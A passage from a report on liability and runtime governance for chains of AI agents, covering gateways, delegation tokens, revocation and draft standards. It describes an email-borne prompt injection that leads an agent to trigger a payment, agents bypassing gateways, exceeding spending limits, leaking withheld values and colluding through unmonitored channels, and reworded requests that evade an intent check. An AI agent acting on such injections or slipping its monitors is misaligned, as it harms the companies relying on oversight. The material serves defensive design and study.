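American guidance has so far concentrated on technical standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 and, as Srinivasan reports, made agents' identity and authentication a core research priority. A NIST concept paper considers how companies could adapt existing identity standards to systems with several agents. Standards like these could give courts better evidence, but they won't determine who is liable.

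### Is there a liability gap?

Srinivasan argues that existing law assumes one developer, one deployer and one user, an assumption that no longer fits chains of agents. In her main example, company X's agent hands a task to company Y's, which calls company Z's, and their interaction causes harm even though no person chose that combination of agents. She sees problems with applying three legal doctrines that might otherwise assign responsibility.

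American product liability has special rules for component parts, and Srinivasan thinks they assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. A court would have to decide whether X "assembled" a product from agents that its agent picked during the task. This looks like an open legal question, and even a perfect log of the task wouldn't settle it.

Her second argument concerns respondeat superior, the doctrine that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongdoing. Srinivasan says it requires the principal to have authorised the agent's specific actions, and that the chain of authorisation breaks when agents delegate between companies. But employers can be liable for acts they never specifically authorised, as long as the employee was acting within the scope of the job. The harder problem is that the doctrine applies to people, so a court would have to stretch it to cover software.

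She adds that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the three companies loses the defence that the AI acted autonomously. The text suggests that all three do, since it applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly caused the harm. It leaves open how to divide the loss among them.

Srinivasan's third argument, about joint wrongdoers, is mainly about proof. A court could hold several companies liable together, but without a record of each handover, the injured person can hardly show which agent caused the harm, and the court has no basis for dividing the fault. She calls this missing traceability the crux of the problem, so by her account much of the liability gap comes from a lack of evidence.

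The opposing view is that current law already makes the people behind the agent answerable. The law firm Baker Botts reads AB 316 as holding accountable those who built, modified or deployed the AI. IMDA takes much the same view of deployers, and section 14 has long let companies make binding contracts through unsupervised software. On this view, a company is answerable for what its agent does in business, much as it would be for a careless employee.

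That is mostly right about the company an injured person dealt with directly, but it is less convincing further along the chain. The homeowner has an obvious defendant in Y, whose agent changed the boiler's pressure. Further along, there may be four deployers, each with evidence that another was at fault. A deployer that took every reasonable precaution may have to explain its conduct to a regulator but owe the homeowner nothing in negligence.

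Some of these disputes need better evidence and others need a rule that doesn't exist yet:

| Dispute | What is mainly missing |
|---|---|
| Did B pass the $10,000 limit to the broker? | Evidence |
| Did someone impersonate B? | Evidence |
| If Y compensates the homeowner, how much can it recover from X? | Evidence, since European law already allows the claim |
| Is a developer responsible for agents that its own agent picks during a task? | Law |
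| Who pays if every company took reasonable care and no product was defective? | Law |
| Must companies log handovers between agents that aren't high-risk? | Law |

Srinivasan would fill the legal gaps with new rules for dividing liability and would also require a log at every handover. The logging requirement would help the buyer more. If B's message turns out to contain the limit, ordinary agency law would put the loss on the broker, so the buyer wouldn't need new liability rules. For now, no general law requires either company to keep that message, so before B sends its first request, the buyer has to get the broker to agree in a contract to keep it.

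## Can routing every interaction through a monitored gateway close the gap?

The buyer could keep its own copy of B's message instead of relying on the broker to keep it. To do this, it could make B send everything through a gateway, a checkpoint that examines each request, forwards or blocks it, and records what happened. When the $14,000 invoice arrived, the buyer would already know what B had asked for.

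This works reliably only if B has no other way to reach the broker. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called the general principle "complete mediation" in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems. It requires a system to check every access to every object, so checking the main route is not enough if other routes exist. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) points out that Saltzer and Schroeder also warned about reusing old decisions, because a system that stores an approval needs a reliable way to detect later changes. The agent in Reid and colleagues' example, which closed a deal above its newly lowered limit, relied on an outdated approval.

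How much a missing log entry proves also depends on whether mediation is complete. Suppose the broker claims that B sent a second message at 10:12, raising the limit to $14,000, and the buyer's gateway has no record of it. If the gateway was B's only route to the broker and its log is sound, B didn't send that message. If a fifth of B's messages travel by other routes, the missing entry proves very little.

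### One request through a gateway

A commercial design from the data company Redpanda shows how such a checkpoint might work. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents*, by Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues (2026), who work at Redpanda, demonstrates the design with agents that manage investment portfolios. One agent researches the market, another recommends trades and a third places orders. The agents run on Google's cloud, outside Redpanda's platform, but all their messages, tool calls and requests to language models pass through the platform.

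In a similar system, B's request to the broker would go through four steps:

1. **Identity lookup.** B presents a credential that the platform issued to it. The gateway looks up which agent this is and whom it is working for. B doesn't supply the principal's name itself, so it can't get the name wrong.
2. **Policy decision.** The gateway compares the request with rules that B cannot change. It might check that the broker is on the approved list, that the amount is at most $10,000 and that B hasn't sent too many orders in the past hour. It can allow the request, refuse it or hold it for a person.
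3. **Forwarding.** If the request passes, the gateway sends it on using the company's credential for the broker's service, which B never holds. If not, B receives an ordinary error message.
4. **Log entry.** The platform records the request, the decision and the reply, and links them to the rest of the task. B doesn't write this record, so it can't leave anything out.

A gateway can make the wrong policy decision if the information it relies on is wrong. In the Redpanda demonstration, a person must approve trades above a set value. Akidau and colleagues argue that an agent can't avoid this by misreporting the value, because the check happens after the agent has made its recommendation. But the value the platform checks appears to be the agent's own estimate. If B estimates a $14,000 order at $9,000, a later check won't catch the error unless the gateway gets the price from another source,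 such as the supplier's quote.

### Where to put the checks

The easiest place to check an agent's actions is inside its own program. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as a set of packages that developers add to their software. Its policy engine evaluates rules before each tool call or message and works with agents in several programming languages. The part that handles identity can run separately, but the policy engine shares a process with the agent, so any code running there could in principle skip the check or change the rules. Microsoft describes the toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation".

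Zou and colleagues are promoting a rival design, and they base their comparison on their own reading of public documentation. Even so, their basic point matters for evidence, because a log from inside the agent's process is useful for tracing an ordinary mistake but less convincing when the agent itself is under suspicion.

AgentKernel, their alternative, puts the checks in a separate layer that holds the agent's private key and controls its access to language models, tools and stored memory. It would also have the operating system limit which files and network addresses a tool can reach while it runs. A gateway alone monitors only the call to the tool, while these limits would also constrain what the tool does next.

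Redpanda's platform is also a separate layer. Both designs depend on the agent having no other credentials for the same services. Zou and colleagues say their entire security argument depends on this assumption, and they leave it to whoever deploys the system to ensure it holds. They also say AgentKernel could run as a library embedded in the agent's application, which seems to bring back the weakness they criticise in Microsoft's toolkit unless the keys and checks stay in a separate process.

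A company can also put checks at the resources agents use, such as a database or a payment service. These checks apply whichever route a request takes, so they can stop an agent that nobody registered. But a resource usually receives only a credential and a request, so it may let an agent read a confidential file, and the email system may then let the same agent write to an outsider, even though company policy forbids emailing outsiders after reading such a file.

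Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, tries to solve this by separating the decision from its enforcement. One component uses the agent's plan, its delegation chain and its earlier actions in the session to make a single decision. The network, the identity system, the machine running the agent and the data store each enforce their part of it. For example, the data store restricts which records the agent can retrieve before it retrieves any.

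If a required part can't enforce the decision, the action doesn't go ahead. For low-stakes actions, Tallam lets some checks finish after the action and reverse it if they fail. Reversal would be little use for an order a supplier has already accepted.

| Placement | Example | Main strength | What its log can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | Microsoft's toolkit | Easy to add | Actions that never call the library |
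| Separate layer holding the credentials | AgentKernel, Redpanda | The agent can't edit the rules or the log | Actions that use other credentials |
| At the resource | The data-store checks in Tallam's architecture | Applies whichever route a request took | Why the agent made the request, and for whom |

A company can combine these placements. Zou and colleagues suggest running Microsoft's toolkit on top of AgentKernel, so that developers keep the toolkit's policy language and AgentKernel enforces the policies.

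### What the designers have measured

AgentKernel is so far only a design, and Zou and colleagues say its performance and security have yet to be tested. They report that Microsoft's toolkit has more than 13,000 software tests, but these check the code and don't measure how much of a company's agent traffic passes through the toolkit. The Redpanda paper describes a working demonstration but doesn't measure its overhead or coverage.

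The Redpanda team later tested a simplified gateway in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026). Agents running on four language models worked on tasks in imitation versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. Some runs used the gateway, while others relied on instructions in the agent's prompt. A run failed if protected data reached the agent, if an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or if the agent completed a forbidden change.

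In the main comparison of the 3,621-trial study, the gateway cut the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. Weighting each cluster of trials equally gave a reduction of 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

The agents also fulfilled fewer requests with the gateway (60.9%) than without it (79.1%), though the rules may have forbidden some of the lost work. Millstone and colleagues also measured how often agents completed permitted work without a leak. The gateway raised that rate by 21.8 points according to one AI judge and by 19.1 according to another.

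In four runs, an agent's answer contained an exact protected value that the gateway had withheld, because the agent had worked it out from other information. So a log showing that an agent never received a record is good evidence about access, but doesn't prove that the agent's answer revealed nothing from the record.

The trial didn't measure coverage, because the researchers routed every call through the gateway. They also didn't test human approval or limits on running totals, so a company that wants a manager's signature or a monthly spending cap can't rely on these results.

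Tallam measured only the software that makes the decisions, which took less than ten microseconds per decision and applied narrowed authority correctly in every trial. But Tallam estimates that identity checks take tens of milliseconds, thousands of times longer, and that detailed data checks could take seconds. Tallam leaves a test of the full system to future work.

Wang, who works at Ond Holdings, the company behind ZeroGate, did measure delay in a real cloud service. ZeroGate requires a signed approval for each exact action, and a gate checks the approval just before releasing the request. Wang ran 4,800 file writes to Microsoft's Azure storage and compared two ways of timing the approval:

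| | Approval at the last moment | Approval in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Final step, one worker | 25 ms | 11 ms |
| Final step, 32 workers | 334 ms | 10 ms |
| Average total time, one worker | 0.05 s | 4.3 s |
| Average total time, 32 workers | 0.48 s | 2.0 s |

The figures for the final step are the times within which 95% of requests finished. Preparing approvals in advance made that step faster but the whole process slower, partly because prepared requests waited in a batch. Preparing them in advance helps if the request would have to wait anyway, as with a report that a company finishes on Monday and releases on Tuesday.

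### What a company can claim to cover

Wang distinguishes observing an action from mediating it. A gateway observes orders if it records them as they pass, and mediates them only if they can't leave without its approval. Companies often have good reason to start with observation, logging what the gateway would have blocked, because this reveals missing connections and badly written rules. But such a log can't show that the gateway would have prevented anything.

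Observation may be enough for an investigator, since it still records who contacted whom. A company that wants to enforce a limit or stop an agent in time needs mediation.

Under Wang's rule, a company should label connections that only observe, and leave uncovered routes out of any claim about enforcement. For example, a company's agents might send 1,000 requests to outsiders in a month. A gateway must approve 700 of them, another system logs 200 without checking them, and 100 travel by a route with no checks or logs. The company can claim to record 90% of the requests and to enforce its rules on 70%.

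The last 300 requests should stay in the total, though a company could easily misuse this rule by leaving them out and claiming 100% enforcement. Elsewhere Wang asks companies to report coverage over all attempted actions within the scope of the claim, including those the system doesn't support.

Tallam's proposed coverage score instead counts the points in an agent's work at which a system can intervene. The seven possible points are forming a plan, retrieving information, choosing a tool, preparing the request, sending it, receiving the reply and sealing the record. A system that can intervene only when the agent sends a request scores one out of seven. The score is a reasonable measure of how closely a company supervises an agent it knows about, but a company could score seven for B and still have 50 unregistered agents that the score doesn't cover.

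To find requests that the gateway missed, Wang suggests listing every route by which agents can affect other systems, then comparing the gateway's log with records at the destination. If the payment system shows 40 orders from agents and the gateway shows 36, at least four bypassed the gateway. A company can check its own payment system this way, but it would need the broker's help to check the broker's system.

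Wang acknowledges that ZeroGate's prototype doesn't achieve complete mediation, because it trusts whoever holds its main credential. Its tests also show that a gateway's approval doesn't prove an action happened. In one test, the program crashed immediately after the gate recorded an approval. The approval was used up, but the file didn't exist until a separate recovery step wrote it. An investigator with only the gate's log could have concluded too early that the file had been written.

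A gateway would help with some of the routes out of governed systems much more than others:

| Route | What a gateway could record | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Task handed to an outside broker | The request and the reply | The broker's internal steps and onward orders |
| Vendor's service with sub-agents | The call and the result | The sub-agents' work |
| Unregistered agent on a laptop | Its requests to resources behind the gateway | Everything else it does |
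| Agent using an employee's password | The actions, under the employee's name | That an agent took them |
| Agents sharing a calendar | Each change and each reading, if storage is covered | Whether one agent's entry caused the other's action |
| Customer's undeclared agent | The conversation | Whether the customer or the agent made each choice |

AgentKernel would go further with the calendar by labeling each stored item with its origin and keeping the label when an agent retrieves the item. An investigator could then at least see which agent wrote the wrong delivery date.

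### Costs and objections

Connecting services to a gateway could be a large part of its cost. Millstone and colleagues' gateway needs a connector for each service, which translates calls into terms the rules can use, such as "update this issue". If a connector leaves out an operation, the company has to block that operation or govern it some other way. A company with 40 services would need 40 connectors and have to update them as the services change. It could start with the few services through which agents can spend money or send data outside the company.

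Delay is a weaker objection for most purchases. Even the 334-millisecond delay in Wang's busiest test would make no difference to an order for server parts, though it could slow an agent that makes thousands of small calls. Human approval takes far longer, which is a good reason to reserve it for large or irreversible orders.

A gateway can also become a single point of failure. If it stops working, agents either stop too or carry on unchecked, and Tallam chooses to stop them. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time would halt purchases for about 43 minutes a month. Most buyers of server parts could tolerate that, but a hospital might not.

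Wang accepts an emergency route if it has limited scope, needs separate authorisation and leaves a record. A gateway that quietly lets requests through whenever it fails would be much worse, because the log would then have gaps just when something was going wrong.

Centralization also concentrates trust. In AgentKernel, a central registry signs every agent's identity, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who stole the registry's signing key could forge any agent's identity. Investigators could then not rely on the names in the log.

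Staff may reasonably object to surveillance, since a record of what agents do also shows what employees ask them to do. Redpanda's platform helps by restricting who can read its records, but the company still collects them. A gateway that stores no message contents, like the one in the delegation-identifier study, protects staff better but would not preserve B's instruction. One compromise is to keep the full text of messages that agents send to outsiders, but only the time, sender and recipient of internal ones. That would be enough to capture the missing exchange between B and C.

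The most serious objection is that a strict gateway may drive people to tools it doesn't cover. If it stops agents from finishing tasks, it could have the same effect as the slow registration that Oswal and Cadeddu warn about. Tallam replies that safety and usefulness mostly go together, because a company won't deploy an agent that it can't control. That is a good answer for a bank deciding whether to approve an agent, but it is less convincing for an employee who already has an unrestricted agent on a laptop.

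Tallam also proposes measuring how often a system wrongly refuses a request or passes one to a person, so the company would at least know when its staff have reason to bypass the gateway. Checks at the resource give staff a stronger reason to use the gateway, since an agent that bypasses it can't get at the company's data or money. These checks don't help if an employee copies the data out first.

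### What the buyer's gateway would settle

In the server-parts purchase, a gateway that stores message contents would record both missing entries, B's instruction and C's reply, so the buyer could see whether B had passed on the limit.

The broker might not accept that log as proof, because the buyer operates the platform and has $4,000 at stake. Akidau and colleagues call their records "tamper-proof", but their design protects the records from the agents and assumes that the platform's operator is honest.

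The gateway also can't record what C told D. As Zou and colleagues note about another system, forwarding a task to an outside agent doesn't bring that agent's own calls, memory or tools under the sender's control. A gateway at the broker could record C's order, but the buyer would have to ask for the record.

The buyer's gateway couldn't have stopped the order either, because nothing passed through the buyer's systems when C placed it at 10:21. The buyer does control its own money, so it could require suppliers to charge an account capped at $10,000 before they accept an order. The $14,000 charge would then have failed, and D would have had no reason to accept. But here the supplier accepted first and sent an invoice later, and refusing to pay doesn't cancel a contract that may already bind the buyer. To turn the order down in time, D would have needed to know the limit and have good reason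 to believe it came from the buyer.

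## Can proof of authority travel with a delegated task?

The supplier's agent D could have refused the $14,000 order if proof of the buyer's $10,000 limit had come with it. Researchers and standards bodies are working on ways to attach such proof to agents' tasks, but the problem is much older than language models.

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to the directory that held a computer's billing records. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem. The compiler had more authority than the user it was acting for, and it used its own authority when it should have used the user's.

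Agents can make the same mistake. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user only wanted a summary, and the finance agent pays. The payment service accepts the request because the credential is valid. A programmer can fix this behaviour in a compiler, which follows fixed rules, but a language model is less predictable, and the misleading text could be in any document it reads.

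One remedy is to let an agent use only the authority that arrives with a task. The finance agent would then have had permission only to read invoices, so the payment would have failed. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies this rule all the way from the user to the last tool.

According to an O'Reilly article by a developer of one proposed remedy, an agent that receives a subtask today usually either reuses the original credential, which gives it too much access, or has no credential, which leaves no record of its authority. In one of the article's examples, an analyst's assistant with access to a database of customer transactions asks another agent to summarise some of them. The second agent then works with customer records that no policy allowed it to see.

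### What a signature proves

Most proposed remedies rely on digital signatures. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the secret key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. If somebody changes "$10,000" to "$14,000" in the signed message, the check fails.

A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true or that the key's owner wanted to send it. If a misleading email persuades an agent to request a payment, the agent's software will sign the request as usual. D also needs to know that the public key really belongs to the buyer, which is easy with a regular customer and harder with a stranger.

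### Tokens that name who is acting

OAuth is the standard behind requests such as "Allow this app to see your calendar?" When the user agrees, an authorisation server gives the app a token, a small piece of data that lets the app read the calendar. This works well when one person authorises one app. If the app is an agent that passes work to another agent, it could pass on its token too, but the calendar service could not then tell the two agents apart.

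Token exchange, an extension to OAuth, deals with this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, released it as RFC 8693 in 2020. An agent sends the authorisation server the token it received and its own credential, and gets a new token back. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the new token can name the user and the acting agent in separate fields, so the agent no longer has to pose as the user. The field for the acting agent can also list the agents that acted before it. For C's order, the token could name the buyer as the party C represents, C as the current actor, and B and A as earlier actors.

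That list would help an investigator, but D could make little use of it when deciding whether to accept the order. Under the standard, a service must base its decision on the current actor and the token's main contents, and treat the earlier actors as background information. The list is also only the server's record of what happened, because A and B don't sign their own entries. And the standard lets the server decide whether each new token carries less authority than the last.

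OAuth's ordinary permissions are too broad for a purchase like this one. Surapani and colleagues point out that a permission such as "email.send" doesn't limit what an agent may send or to whom. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token carry the details of a particular transaction, which could include a price limit.

Token exchange also needs a server that both sides trust. This is simple inside the buyer's company. But when B hands the task to the broker, the broker may have no reason to trust the buyer's server, and the broker's systems may interpret the permissions it grants differently.

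### Limits that a holder can add but not remove

A capability token carries the authority itself and conditions on its use. Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, are a well-known example. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a condition before passing it on, without contacting a server, but can't remove the conditions that are already there.

Macaroons achieve this with a keyed hash, a short code that software computes from a message and a secret key. It is easy to compute the code from the key but practically impossible to work backwards. Suppose the buyer's system has a secret key K and issues a token for $10,000. If B then adds a limit of $8,000, the two codes are:

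- s₀ = MAC(K, "orders for the buyer, at most $10,000")
- s₁ = MAC(s₀, "at most $8,000")

MAC is the keyed hash. B uses the old code, s₀, as the key to compute the new code, s₁. It then gives C both conditions and s₁, but not s₀. C would need s₀ to remove the $8,000 condition, and it can't work out s₀ from s₁. The buyer's system can check the token by starting from K and repeating both calculations.

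This narrowing of authority at each hop is called attenuation. It restricts only agents further down the chain, because B still holds s₀ and could use the $10,000 token itself.

Only someone who knows K can check a macaroon, so D would have to send the macaroon to the buyer's system to be checked. Newer designs such as Biscuit use public keys instead, so D could check the token without contacting the buyer's system once it had the buyer's public key.

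Either kind of token can be stolen, and a thief who copies one may be able to use it. To prevent this, the issuer can tie the token to a key that only the rightful holder has. The holder signs each request with that key, so a stolen copy is useless without the key. An IETF standard called DPoP does this for OAuth tokens.

### The purchase with a token attached

Suppose A gives B a token for orders of up to $10,000. B wants to leave room in the budget for delivery, so it narrows the token to $8,000, restricts it to server parts and makes it valid for one hour. B sends it to C at 10:05. At 10:21, C places its $14,000 order and attaches the token. D would check the following:

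| Condition | Token | C's order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Signed with the buyer's key | Signature valid | Pass |
| Goods | Server parts | Server parts | Pass |
| Time | Until 11:05 | 10:21 | Pass |
| Price | At most $8,000, and at most $10,000 | $14,000 | Fail |

Every condition must hold, so D rejects the order. It would also reject an order for $9,000, which satisfies A's limit but not B's. D can make these checks without seeing the messages between B and C.

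If D accepts the order without checking, the token is still evidence that C had authority to spend up to $8,000. But it doesn't show what B told C. B might have attached the token and also written, "Go up to $14,000 if you have to, and we'll sort out the paperwork later." The token also doesn't prove that the language model inside C ever received the limit, because ordinary software could have attached the token to the order.

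The token could still change the supplier's legal position, because a supplier that received the limit with the order would find it hard to rely on the broker's apparent authority to exceed that limit. To get this benefit, the buyer would have to tell its suppliers to refuse orders without a token, since otherwise C could leave the token out.

A price limit on each order also doesn't limit total spending. C could place one order for $7,000 with D and another with a different supplier, and both would pass. To prevent this, the suppliers would need to check with a shared service that records how much of the $8,000 C has already spent. Surapani and colleagues see a similar gap with information. An agent with permission to read a calendar, an inbox and a contact list could combine them to work out something nobody meant to reveal.

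The buyer could also avoid giving C any spending power. In an example from the O'Reilly article, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to carry it out. Only the banking agent needs permission to move money, as long as it can verify where the request came from. Similarly, C could find the parts and bring back a quote, and A could then place the order. This adds a step but keeps the commitment inside the buyer's own perimeter, and it may be the simplest solution for an occasional large order.

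### Can software check whether a task still has the same purpose?

A token can limit price, time and type of goods, but C could obey them all and still act against the buyer's wishes. It might spend $7,900 on overpriced server parts from a supplier that pays the broker a commission. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) tries to detect changes of purpose as well as excess authority. The design is for US federal agencies, where a benefits request might pass from one agency's agent to a contractor's and then to another agency's.

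In SentinelAgent, a central service checks every handover and signs every token. Agents can't sign tokens themselves, so B would have to ask the service for a narrower one. The service enforces seven properties, illustrated here with the purchase:

| Property | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority narrowing | An agent can't pass on permissions it doesn't have | B can't let C change the buyer's bank details |
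| Intent preservation | Each subtask must fit the original request | "Compare suppliers" fits, "copy the customer list" doesn't |
| Policy preservation | Rules on the original task apply at every hop | The buyer's privacy rules also apply to C |
| Reconstruction | An investigator can trace any action back to a person | C's order leads back through B and A to the buyer |
| Containment | The service limits what an agent can do after it detects a violation | C can't place more orders once the service revokes its token |
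| Permitted calls | An agent can use only the functions on its list | C can request quotes but not cancel contracts |
| Permitted outputs | An agent can return only approved types of result | C can return a quote but not a staff list |

Each token contains a hash of the one before it, and the service stores the tokens, so an investigator can follow the hashes back to the person who made the request. Each token also includes a description of the subtask. For B's handover, this would preserve a summary of the job, but nothing else that B wrote to C.

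Patil explains that six of the seven properties hold if the service is programmed correctly, although the paper less carefully describes all seven as "proven" at one point. Patil tested the design of those six with a model checker, a program that tries every situation a simplified model can reach. It explored 2,744,789 situations in the larger of two versions and found no violations. That is good evidence that the rules are consistent with one another, but the prototype's roughly 350 lines of code could still contain mistakes.

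Another of the paper's formal results is weaker than it sounds, because it is true by definition. Patil considers all 126 ways an attacker could evade some but not all of the seven properties, and reports that at least one property always remains.

Patil wrote the 516 test scenarios, 150 of which were attacks. SentinelAgent blocked all the attacks and none of the 366 legitimate requests. But on this benchmark, the checks on calls and outputs got the same result without the intent check. Patil acknowledges designing the attacks so that one of the three checks could catch them.

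Further tests used other attack methods, including unusual web addresses, reused tokens and requests written by a language model. SentinelAgent stopped all of these attacks too. The paper's text lists 120 attacks and 53 legitimate requests, while its summary table lists 119 and 57. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result, but Patil agrees that a benchmark by outside attackers would be stronger evidence.

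The intent check has three stages. It first looks for forbidden words such as "exfiltrate". A small language model then checks whether the subtask contradicts the original request. Finally, a rule overrides any contradiction the model finds if the subtask contains ordinary work words such as "verify" or "calculate" and no forbidden words.

Without extra training, the model caught only 1.7% of malicious requests in government language. After training on 190 examples, it caught 88.3% but also raised false alarms on 12.3% of legitimate requests. The override removed these false alarms. When an attacker reworded the requests to sound harmless, the intent check caught only 3 of 23 (13%), so the true rate could be from about 5% to 32%.

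Patil doubts that better software could solve this completely, and gives eight instructions that could be either innocent or harmful. For example, an agent that "assesses applicant records for potential program ineligibility" might be reviewing applicants fairly or looking for excuses to reject them. The untrained model flagged none of the eight. Patil draws an analogy with Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can decide every question about what other programs do, but says the analogy isn't a formal proof. The examples are convincing without one, because the instructions' wording doesn't contain the information the check needs.

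Patil answers that the intent check only has to stop some attacks early, and the other checks will catch the rest. Those checks can catch an attack that needs a forbidden function or produces a forbidden type of output, but they would miss the order for overpriced parts, because the order is permitted and C would return an ordinary receipt.

SentinelAgent, as Patil describes it, might not stop the $14,000 order. Its list of permitted calls specifies which functions an agent can use and at which addresses, but not which values it can enter. It would treat a $14,000 order the same as an $8,000 one unless someone added a price check.

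The guarantees also depend on the central service, and Patil accepts that an attacker who took it over could defeat them all. Patil simulated a version with three copies of the service, at least two of which had to sign each token, and it kept working when any one copy failed. This makes the service more reliable, but companies still have to agree on who runs it. Federal agencies could probably agree, and a marketplace could run one for its members, but a buyer, a broker and a supplier that have never dealt with each other have no obvious choice of operator.

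The prototype signs its tokens with a shared secret, much like a macaroon. Anyone who can check such a token can also forge one, so if the buyer and the broker both knew the secret, neither could use a token to prove what the other had approved. Public-key signatures would fix this.

Patil leaves two other problems open. Agents could conspire through a channel that the service doesn't monitor, or influence each other without a handover, as when one agent acts on another's mistaken calendar entry.

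### A design without a central service

*AIP* (2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which the O'Reilly article's author is helping to develop. For a single tool call, the protocol uses a signed token of 356 bytes. For longer delegation chains, it uses Biscuit tokens, and each hop adds a block of 340 to 380 bytes. A token with four blocks would be about 1.5 kilobytes, much smaller than the documents that agents exchange.

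The protocol also adds little delay. In a test with agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. SentinelAgent takes about 20 milliseconds per step, mostly for the intent check.

The protocol rejected all 600 attacks in its developers' tests, including two kinds that simpler tokens missed: delegating to more agents than the token allowed, and avoiding the audit trail. But *AIP* compares the protocol only with basic tokens and with no authentication, and leaves a comparison with a full OAuth system to future work. The developers have not yet tested the protocol on real delegation between organisations, where the buyer would need it most.

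Patil says the protocol doesn't try to verify intent. The O'Reilly article recommends that tokens include a purpose, since reading a report to brief the finance director is different from reading it to send figures to an outside charting service. Recording a purpose is much easier than verifying it, and could still be useful. If B's token had stated "replacement parts for existing servers" and C had bought parts for new ones, an investigator could at least compare the order with the stated purpose.

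### Taking authority back

Suppose the buyer cancels the purchase at 10:10, while C is still looking for a supplier. C presents its token at 10:21. If D checks the signature and the conditions on its own, they all pass, because the token is valid until 11:05 and D doesn't know about the cancellation.

D could check with the buyer's system whether the token is still valid. This is the safest method, but D can't accept orders when that system is down. The buyer could instead notify everyone who might receive the token when it withdraws it. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in and sharing access, has a standard called CAEP that lets an issuer immediately tell other services that it has withdrawn access, but only if those services have subscribed. The buyer doesn't know which supplier C will choose, so D probably hasn't subscribed.

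SentinelAgent varies how it handles revoked tokens according to the risk of the action. For payments and deletions, agents need the service's approval for every call, so they can't make any more once it revokes their token. For medium-risk actions, agents check at regular intervals whether their token has been revoked. An agent that checks every 30 seconds and makes two calls a second could make up to 60 calls after its token is revoked. For low-risk actions, the service relies on a later audit.

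When the service revokes a token, it also revokes every token that descends from it. For a chain of two tokens, this took 0.009 milliseconds, which covers only the update to the service's own records. A supplier that doesn't consult the service would still accept a revoked token.

Tokens that expire quickly need no messages about cancellations, but agents have to keep renewing them. For a task that takes an hour:

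| Token lifetime | Renewals during the task | Longest time a cancelled token stays usable |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0 | 60 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 3 | 15 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 11 | 5 minutes |
| 1 minute | 59 | 1 minute |

If C had received a five-minute token at 10:05, it would have needed a new one by 10:10, which the buyer could have refused. But C would have needed several renewals in an ordinary purchase too, and any failure at the buyer's end could have interrupted C's work. Surapani and colleagues warn that when people have to approve each renewal, they start approving without reading or choose to have the system remember their approval. Even if nobody cancels anything, a token can also remain valid well after the task is finished.

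Patil suggests reducing authority gradually, with half-lives from 15 minutes for high-risk actions to 24 hours for low-risk ones. That might suit some permissions, but it would be awkward for a budget. With a 15-minute half-life, C's $8,000 limit would have fallen to about $3,800 by 10:21, and D would have had to reject a valid order for $7,500.

For orders like this one, the buyer would do best to require a final check with its own system just before a supplier accepts. Low-risk work, such as comparing prices, can use longer-lasting tokens.

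### Which of these are standards?

Several of the building blocks are established, but the designs that combine them for chains of agents are mostly drafts:

| Work | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | IETF standard | Naming the user and the acting agent |
| DPoP (RFC 9449) | IETF standard | Making stolen tokens useless |
| CAEP | OpenID Foundation standard | Telling subscribers about withdrawn access |
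| AIMS | Individual IETF draft, as of April 2026 | Combining existing standards for agents |
| Agent Identity Protocol | Internet-Draft | Tokens that record a delegation chain |
| NIST's agent identity project | In planning, as of November 2026 | Showing companies how to apply existing standards |

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, so a draft doesn't have the IETF's approval. The AIMS draft treats agents much like other software that needs credentials, and links each agent to the person or organisation that owns it. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, its security section still read "TODO Security". But they report that the payments company Block already runs a similar combination of standards, so parts of the approach work in practice.

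The OpenID Foundation's proposals for agents also build on existing standards. One lets an agent request approval through the user's phone, even if the user logged out hours ago. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with the number of requests agents would send.

The common protocols for connecting agents don't solve this problem. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent that logs in to a Model Context Protocol server can typically use every tool on it. Agent2Agent lets agents cooperate without revealing their plans, tools or instructions. This protects companies' secrets, but Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that it also makes it harder to verify what an agent did and decide who is liable.

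In the United States, NIST is still working out what to do. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises voluntary guidelines and support for open protocols. In February, NIST asked companies in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) whether a practical demonstration would be useful. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a talk on 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses and describes a demonstration project as "planned".

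In mid-November, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence") still called the project "potential" and invited more comments. By then, NIST had published a summary of the responses and drawn on them for a post about weak security practices. The post describes many of the problems as ones that have troubled identity systems for decades.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no protocol in use can prove which person authorised an agent's action at the third or fourth hop. The server-parts purchase has four hops. Surapani and colleagues find that the new designs share the main principles, such as keeping a record of the delegation chain and narrowing authority at each hop, but they caution that this finding rests on a few early proposals.

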